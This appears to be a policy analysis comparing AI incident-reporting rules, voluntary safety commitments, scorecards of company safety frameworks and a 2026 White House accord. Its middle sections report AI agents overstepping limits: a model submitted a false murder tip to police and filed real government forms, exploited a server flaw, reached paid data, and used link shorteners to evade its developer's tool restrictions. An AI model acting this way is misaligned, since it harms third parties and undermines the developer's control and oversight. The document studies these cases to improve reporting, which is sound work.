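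State requirements could also diverge. New York's office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, including sending frameworks directly to the state. CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would define covered developers by how much they spend on computing power. If it passed in that form, a company might have to comply in Michigan but not in California, because the states would no longer share one definition of a covered developer.

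A federal law could make the rules uniform again, but it could also weaken the minimum requirements. Anthropic argues in a later policy proposal that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if it replaces them with rules at least as strong as the proposal's own. Illinois's law already contains a similar test in its equivalence clause, which lets developers switch to a federal regime only if that regime also requires them to hire an independent auditor.

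## Reporting the same incident to several bodies

A company has only days to report an incident, and its staff may have to describe the same event to several authorities while engineers are still working out what happened. The authorities also differ on which events they want reported and how soon. By contrast, a company can spend months on a safety framework and then use much the same text in California, New York and the EU.

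### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Both definitions appear in the OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025).

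Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define "incident" and "hazard" differently from the OECD. They count both harm events and near misses as incidents, and reserve "hazard" for a flaw in a system before anything has happened. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a hospital's patient records, but staff restore them from a backup before anyone is treated. Wei and Heim would call this a near miss, and therefore an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it is probably a hazard. Two databases using these different definitions could therefore publish different incident totals for the same year, even if they recorded the same events.

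Legislators use narrower terms that exclude most near misses. The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", and the laws in California and New York cover "critical safety incidents".

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD wanted countries to agree on a reporting format before building separate systems, because aligning the systems later would cost more. Its staff collected 88 possible criteria from four sources, including an AI incident database and a product recall portal. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

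Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the event, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The optional ones include the country, the people affected, the system's level of autonomy, and any steps the company took in response.

The date, the name of the AI system and the name of its developer are also optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a member of the public may not know which model is behind a chatbot. But a report with only the OECD's seven mandatory items would be a poor substitute for a legal notice. It could omit the date and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model, both of which California's four-item form requires. A California notice would lack the OECD's ratings of severity and harm.

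Perset and colleagues present the framework as a complement to national rules and a possible basis for both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Countries can make more of the criteria mandatory. The paper leaves open how the framework aligns with the Hiroshima reporting framework, although the OECD runs both.

The Hiroshima questionnaire covers how an organisation handles incidents and has no fields for recording what happened in a particular case. A company could describe an excellent procedure whether it had ten serious incidents that year or none.

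### Triggers, deadlines and recipients

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
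| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; normally 15 otherwise | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate public authority |
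| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, medical devices and border control. Their providers were due to start reporting in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules.

The EU code also requires more follow-up than California does. After the first report, a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

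California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside any test designed to provoke deception.

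*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for the worst risks, it is a mistake to require harm before an incident must be reported. A developer may see its model help someone make a biological weapon but never learn whether that person used it. The paper cites the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. It found that, of the triggers in California's law, only the one for deception works without confirmed harm. The EU code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches might be another exception, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, so it is unclear whether a company must report one that has caused no other serious harm.

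When the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, it named the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework among the international efforts it wanted to align with. Alignment could make the fields on the two forms more similar, but it does not make an OECD submission count as a report under Article 73.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

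Anthropic had told the model not to sign in to or register on websites, give out personal details, buy anything or send anything "destructive", according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). An instruction like this leaves the model to judge whether something like a false murder tip is "destructive".

The tip was in the site's records, but it was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them.

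Two days later, Anthropic published the case with several others in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Another model had submitted forms on a real government website. A State Department spokesman said the forms were visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

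Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Which rules would have applied

The OECD's framework is the easiest to apply because anyone can use it for a hazard as well as an incident. The Philadelphia tip could fill in the mandatory fields like this:

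| Mandatory field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Title | False murder tip submitted by an AI model |
| Description | The model completed a real police form while practising web tasks |
| Relation of the AI system to the event | Direct cause, perhaps with human error in the instructions |
| Submitter | Anthropic, as the developer |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's report and the police statement |
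| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Public interest, although no harm is known to have occurred |

The last two entries are debatable. The event is an incident if the police time spent finding the tip in October counts as harm to the community. It would clearly have been one if officers had questioned an innocent person because of the tip.

Under California law, the tip was almost certainly not a critical safety incident, because it injured nobody and had no connection with a catastrophic risk. The deception trigger covers deception of the developer, but here the model misled the police. The link-shortening case comes closer to qualifying, because Claude got around a control that Anthropic had imposed. But a regulator would still have to show that the model used deception and that the episode revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The higher risk would be hard to show because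 the impact was minimal.

It is also unclear which of these models are "frontier models" in the legal sense. Haiku is Anthropic's family of smaller models, and public information does not show whether Haiku 4.5 exceeds California's computing threshold. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic测试中的AI智能体擅自访问政府网站、提交虚假表单，公司已向白宫汇报* (2026) that Anthropic described the model that submitted the government forms as unreleased and not a frontier model. If the model also falls outside the statute's definition, California's incident rules would not apply to it, however much harm it did.

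New York's law was not yet in force. It would probably have produced the same answer, since its definitions largely follow California's.

The police tip did not cause serious harm to health, property or infrastructure, which are among the harms the EU code covers. A lawyer could argue that it falls under the fundamental rights category, but the reported wording did not identify a suspect. The server case is a stronger candidate for reporting because the code sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, though Anthropic would presumably answer that the breach was not serious. This part of the code is based on Article 55 of the Act, which also does not specify whether the effects have to occur in the EU.

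Article 73 did not apply. Anthropic was not testing a high-risk system, and the police site was in Philadelphia, so no EU country's authority would have been the right one to notify.

On the most natural reading, none of the four sets of rules required a report about the tip. But *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded by telling companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately, and called this "not optional". That instruction is broad enough that it would cover another false tip, though it gives a company less help than a statute in deciding which minor errors to leave out.

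The reporting duties would overlap in a worse case. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and disabled a hospital's systems in an EU country, and a patient died, the developer might have to report to New York within 72 hours (once that state's law is in force), to the AI Office within ten days and to California within 15. If the damage to the hospital's operations was serious and irreversible, the developer would have to report to the AI Office within two days. If more patients were in imminent danger, California's 24-hour deadline could come first.

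### Several small events with one cause

Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Together, the police tip, the visa forms and the shortened links look like one fault that appears in different models and on different websites, but a regulator who assessed them separately would see three minor errors.

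Gomez and colleagues found that neither California's law nor the EU AI Act has a working method for assessing related events together. EU rules for banks and other financial firms do have one, which requires firms to combine technology incidents with the same root cause. The paper proposes a similar step for AI, followed by a separate check for near misses that reveal a fault likely to affect other systems. The October cases would have a good chance of passing that check, despite causing little harm.

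The evidence for the proposal is limited. The researchers applied their own criteria to ten incidents they had selected. This can show how a definition fails, but not how often. The criteria excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers had included as a near miss.

### When the clock starts

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when it occurs. Of the 81 days before the police heard about the Philadelphia tip, only those after Anthropic's staff found it would have counted. For example, if staff had found the tip on 1 October and it had qualified for reporting in both states, the deadline would have been 4 October in New York and 16 October in California. A notice sent on 7 October would have been late in New York but on time in California.

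An earlier case shows how long it can take to discover an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth incident in August, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that automated filters picked out and found no further cases of similar severity.

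A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident is fair to a company that could not have known about it earlier, but it also gives a company that never searches its records fewer deadlines to meet. Legislators could require companies to search for incidents, but a Hiroshima report is already a suitable place for a company to explain how often it searches, which records it includes and who reviews the results.

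The OECD published Anthropic's second Hiroshima report a week before the disclosure, so the report could hardly have covered this episode. Unless Anthropic updates it early, readers may have to wait until autumn 2027 for an account of what changed.

### Why a single form would not be enough

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven dimensions on which the systems differ. The table compares three of the AI schemes on those dimensions.

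| Dimension | California notice | EU code report | OECD incident framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability and emergency response | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, and members of the public, to the state | Signatories to the AI Office | Anyone, to the OECD or a national authority |
| Type of incident | Safety, plus security breaches that cause injury | Safety, rights and security | Mainly safety and rights |
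| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Mostly actual harm | Harm, near misses and hazards |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary code that supports a legal duty | Voluntary unless a country makes it mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Confidential | Mostly confidential | Reporter identified to the recipient |
| What happens afterwards | Possible state action and anonymised summaries | Questions, corrective orders or fines | Analysis and comparison |

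The policy goal explains many of the other differences between reporting systems. A system meant for learning needs candid reports about small mistakes, and people are less candid when the recipient can fine them. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage to pursue both learning and accountability, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers.

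This is also a reason to keep the legal triggers fairly narrow. If every stray form submission carried a 72-hour deadline and a possible $1 million penalty, companies would send New York many trivial notices written by lawyers. Researchers studying how agents fail would still want to know about those submissions, but a voluntary channel is better suited to collecting them, if companies use it.

Recipients also need different facts. The Philadelphia police had to know which tip to disregard. An AI researcher would want the model's instructions and the steps it took, but not the tip number. A form covering both sets of facts would slow down the urgent notice.

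It can be useful to have more than one report about the same event. In one cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic followed with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, so readers can compare the tester's account with the developer's. A further source can also add information that others missed. In the US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and extra details for another 7% that had also come from someone else.

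A common set of basic fields would still save work. Companies could send every recipient the date, the model's name and a plain description, and each authority could add its own questions. Wei and Heim mention a similar option, a shared reporting standard for separate systems. The OECD's 29 criteria would be a reasonable starting point if the date and the model's name became mandatory for companies.

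Some differences have no such justification. California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way and require reports from the same developers, but California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. The seven dimensions don't explain that gap, and a shared form would not close it. One of the legislatures would have to change its deadline, or both states would have to accept the same federal report.

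## Summit commitments and companies' own safety frameworks

Some practices that developers must now report by law began as promises to governments. In 2023, the White House persuaded 15 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to make eight voluntary commitments. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

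The Hiroshima code, which the G7 finished in October 2023, covers the same eight subjects as the White House commitments. The White House did not set up any way to monitor what companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says later schemes should correct this flaw.

### What companies promised in Seoul and New Delhi

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris.

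The companies repeated the White House promises almost item by item and added a new one, to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. The text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable", with examples
- explain which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds
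- describe what it will do if a model reaches one
- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk down far enough.

Each Seoul signatory publishes its own safety framework. If details are too sensitive to publish, the company shares them with "trusted actors" such as its home government. The signatories did not agree on a common format for the frameworks or on a body to receive them. The commitments also do not make anyone responsible for checking which companies have published, so outsiders such as METR keep a list of those that have.

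Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process has a questionnaire and a recipient, the OECD, but its code does not set thresholds for severe risk or require companies to set their own. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire narrows this gap by including a question about when severe risks become "unreasonable". The question follows the Seoul wording so closely that the OECD probably borrowed it, so a company with a Seoul framework can answer from that document. However, describing a threshold to the OECD does not commit a company to stopping when a model crosses it.

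Companies made much narrower promises at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their AI, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, and the Indian companies Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

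Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that any commitments at all were a good sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but none of these topics had reached the official outcome. The two promises could still produce useful data, such as usage statistics that would help governments study AI's effect on jobs, but a company can keep both without saying anything about severe risks.

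### The documents behind the promises

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) as having published nothing comparable.

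Together, safety frameworks and the system cards that report each model's test results cover most of what companies promised in Washington and Seoul to make public. They also contain much of the information the OECD asks for, so a company would naturally link to them from its Hiroshima report.

If given only a link, readers have to compare the documents themselves, although these were not written for comparison. The table shows how four companies described a threshold for help with weapons in the frameworks that METR analysed.

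| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and use them |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Microsoft | People with some scientific education, or experts | Develop and deliver a known threat, or a novel one in the case of experts |
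| G42 | Someone with introductory experience in biology | Develop a biological weapon |

OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, while the quoted thresholds from the other three do not specify a year. If a model helps a novice no more than a search engine and chatbot from 2025 would, it might cross OpenAI's threshold, because those tools are better than the ones from 2021, but not the threshold of a company that compares it with current tools. In a Hiroshima report, a company could explain its threshold and baseline in two sentences. If it only links to the framework, every reader has to find them there.

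The OECD mostly asks what organisations do now, so a link to a framework can also fail to answer its question. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes frameworks as setting out tests and safeguards that developers "intend to implement". A company that answers with its framework is describing what it has promised to do, and readers need its system cards to see whether it kept the promise.

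Companies' safety frameworks also leave out much of the Hiroshima code. In December 2025, OpenAI's framework covered three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Linking to that framework would not answer the OECD's questions about privacy, copyright or AI-generated content.

The last problem is that frameworks change. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) calls on Anthropic to reverse that version's "walk-back on pause commitments". Someone who follows a link to the policy in a 2025 report could now find the weaker text, without learning that the commitment was stronger when the company filed the report. Copying the relevant commitment into the report, with the version number, would prevent this.

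### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and resolved the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

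The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI had the highest score at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple had the lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These scores measure public evidence, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would score badly. This is a serious limitation because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or images received full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

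Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The paper gives the average score as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results, because it lists Palantir among the companies with 0% in one place but gives it 100% in the table of scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no evidence that satisfied the researchers.

These results describe 2024, and disclosure has since improved. By December 2025, 11 of the 12 published frameworks included measures to protect model weights, according to METR. The 11 included the frameworks of Meta, Cohere and Nvidia, which had all scored zero. Written measures are still weaker evidence than an audit, but they give outsiders specific claims to check.

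Progress on sharing information is harder to judge. At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it said they had done so, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the Forum did not say which companies took part or what kinds of incidents they shared.

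Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with companies' own accounts, and sometimes disagreed with them. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models. The researchers credited Meta for public reporting, but held that sharing information meant something beyond publishing it.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) compared the third draft of the EU code's safety section with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures in the draft, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Most of the measures therefore had some precedent in company documents, but those companies would not necessarily have complied with them, because a relevant passage may commit a company to much less than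 the measure requires.

Lily Stelling also led a stricter study at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI got 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

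The scores are low partly because the benchmark draws on aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. That is three times the median, and each practice needed to reach it already appears in at least one company's framework.

Some of the gaps are basic. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and almost none described a process for finding kinds of risk they had not already listed. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

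The study scores only what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published in August, omitted them. Companies had promised in Seoul to explain such changes publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

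### The 2026 scorecard and credit for Hiroshima reports

The newest broad scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* of July 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators in total. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

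The reviewers' main complaint was that even leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. That condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or release a model whose risks are intolerable, because the Seoul text makes no exception based on competitors' actions. A company could reply that the same text lets its approach "evolve", provided the company explains why.

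One of this scorecard's indicators gives companies credit for filing a Hiroshima report, and others cover the EU code and the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall grade | Hiroshima report | EU code | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Filed | Signed | Published |
| OpenAI | C | Filed | Signed | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | Filed | Signed | Published |
| Meta | D+ | None | Declined | Published |
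| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- | None | No public position | Promised but not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | No public position | Did not sign |
| xAI | F | None | Safety chapter only | Published |
| DeepSeek | F | None | No public position | Did not sign |
| Mistral AI | F | None | Signed | Promised but not published |

A Hiroshima report adds little to a company's score. The Hiroshima indicator is one of ten in the area of information sharing, and reviewers decide for themselves how much each one matters. If they weighted all ten equally, a report would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, or about 0.07 points on a scale that goes up to 4.3. Google DeepMind finished 0.69 points ahead of Meta, so its report would account for about a tenth of that gap.

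The institute describes all three filings as "substantive" but does not grade individual answers, so a report full of links could get as much credit as a detailed one. The institute finished collecting evidence before the OECD published any second-round reports. Its label for the three Chinese companies, "Not based in G7 nation", is misleading because companies from Israel and India, which are also outside the G7, have filed reports.

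The other two scoring exercises give no credit for Hiroshima reports. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before the OECD opened the Hiroshima reporting framework, and Stelling and colleagues assessed only companies' safety frameworks. To get a better score from SaferAI, a company therefore has to improve its safety framework, and describing a stronger practice only in its Hiroshima report would not help.

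### Whether overlapping promises let companies choose the easiest

Wang and colleagues list several ways a company can avoid a voluntary commitment. It can decline to join, carry out only part of what it agreed to, or act in a way that nobody can verify. When several commitments overlap, it can also join only the least demanding one (forum shopping).

Meta's choices fit this criticism fairly well. It made the White House, Seoul and New Delhi promises, which left it a lot of room to decide what counted as keeping them, but it refused to sign the EU code, which contains detailed measures, and has not answered the OECD's questionnaire. However, Meta did publish a safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored slightly above Google DeepMind's.

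Mistral fits this pattern less well, because it signed the EU code, the most demanding of these schemes, but had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. It may prefer to show its procedures to a regulator rather than publish them. This shows that joining one scheme is a poor guide to what a company does under another, though it doesn't prove a motive.

Companies don't always keep promises made to a specific recipient, either. At the UK's 2023 summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. Six months later, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a voluntary system that had begun to weaken before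 governments had a lasting replacement. Two months later, companies made further voluntary promises in the White House accord.

Defenders of the promises can reply that repetition turned a few companies' habits into normal practice, which legislators could then require. It is hard for a company to call a practice unworkable when its competitors have already published their own versions of it. Thresholds are the clearest example. Anthropic used them in 2023, the Seoul signatories promised them in 2024, and nine of the 12 frameworks METR examined in December 2025 had them. By then, the EU code and California's law both called for them.

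This reply is convincing about the kinds of documents companies now produce, but less so about how demanding they are, because the state laws let each developer choose its own thresholds. The laws do make it easier to see when a developer weakens its framework. If a large developer covered by California's law deleted its thresholds today, as xAI did in 2025, it would have to explain the change publicly.

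## The White House accord and proposals in Congress

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord covers the models that companies sell today. It is voluntary and much shorter than the state laws, but it includes a promise to hire outside auditors, which California and New York do not require and Hiroshima reporting does not involve.

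### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign. Trump published the text and signatures on his social network, Truth Social. Together they fill two pages, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

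The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes or paraphrases the main provisions. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
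2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Suppose a company tests an AI agent in a closed environment and has software that raises an alarm if the agent reaches an outside website. The internal team could test this control by sending a test agent to a harmless outside page and checking whether the alarm goes off. The auditor could repeat the test, then read the records of earlier alarms to see how staff responded. If staff had ignored half of them, the auditor, who is outside the company, would tell the board committee.

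This example resembles the problem the companies were facing. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

The auditor is to assess only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the alarm covers only the company's flagship model, the auditor could truthfully report that it works, even though other models run without one.

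Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

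California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could give the accord some force before then. If a large developer announced that an independent auditor had checked its controls against biological weapons risks when none had, the state's attorney general might be able to sue. The violation would be the false statement, since California has no power to enforce the accord.

### The deadlines and their order

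The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies met with the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, and agreed on five dates. The White House statement names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. The table follows *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), published on 6 December.

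| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and review compliance |

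The deadlines are in an odd order, because companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need any standards for the auditor to check against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. The first board reviews will therefore probably rely on what the company's own staff report.

The wording also varies in strength. The companies "committed" to having the standards in place, but each "will aim to" have its board committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report also says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than assessing controls. Monitoring safety might include testing the model itself, while assessing controls might only mean checking that the company ran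 its tests. Companies could hire very different firms depending on which description they follow.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the companies also have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and that neither they nor the White House has defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. The accord does give three examples, which an auditor could use as a starting point. Faisal also writes that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. That could make it easier to agree on common standards, which the companies have promised to discuss at regular meetings.

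### Who will see the auditors' findings

The accord says that its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. As quoted, however, it sends an auditor's findings to the board committee, not to the government, and does not require companies to publish the findings, a summary of them or the auditor's name. Of the five steps agreed in December, only the roadmap involves an announcement, and it will describe planned controls rather than audit results.

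A customer could therefore learn that a supplier has an auditor without learning what the auditor found. Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted audit report from 2028, so a company covered by that law could save work by hiring one firm for both tasks. The company would still have to make sure the firm met the Illinois rules on independence and checked the company's published framework, which the accord does not mention.

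Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some findings private. A full description of a broken alarm could help an attacker, and staff may speak more openly to an auditor who reports only to the board. But a company could publish the auditor's name, the models and controls covered, the date and the number of serious unresolved problems without revealing how to exploit them.

A Hiroshima report would suit this information because it is public and dated. But an auditor hired in December would barely have started by 15 January, the OECD's cutoff for its next analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally have to file again until autumn 2027, though they could update their reports earlier.

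### What each scheme has that the other lacks

| | White House accord | Hiroshima framework |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Six American companies | 44 organisations with published reports by the end of November 2026 |
| Main subject | Controls on dangerous capabilities and unintended access | Risk management in general, including privacy, copyright and AI-generated content |
| Outside check | Independent auditor or evaluator | None on whether answers are true |
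| Who receives the results | A committee of the company's board | Anyone |
| If a company fails to deliver | No stated penalty | Possible removal from the OECD's brand page |

The accord's signatories and the Hiroshima participants overlap only partly. Meta and xAI signed the accord but have never filed a Hiroshima report. Most Hiroshima participants would have to adapt the accord before using it as a template, because a small firm that rents an AI model does not control how it is trained and may not have independent board members.

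A company in both schemes could fix the main weakness of each by having its auditor check the claims in its Hiroshima report, such as whether all new staff receive security training. The accord contains no provision for this, and the auditor's assignment would have to extend beyond the controls on dangerous capabilities. The extra cost should be modest for claims that the auditor can check against existing staff and training records.

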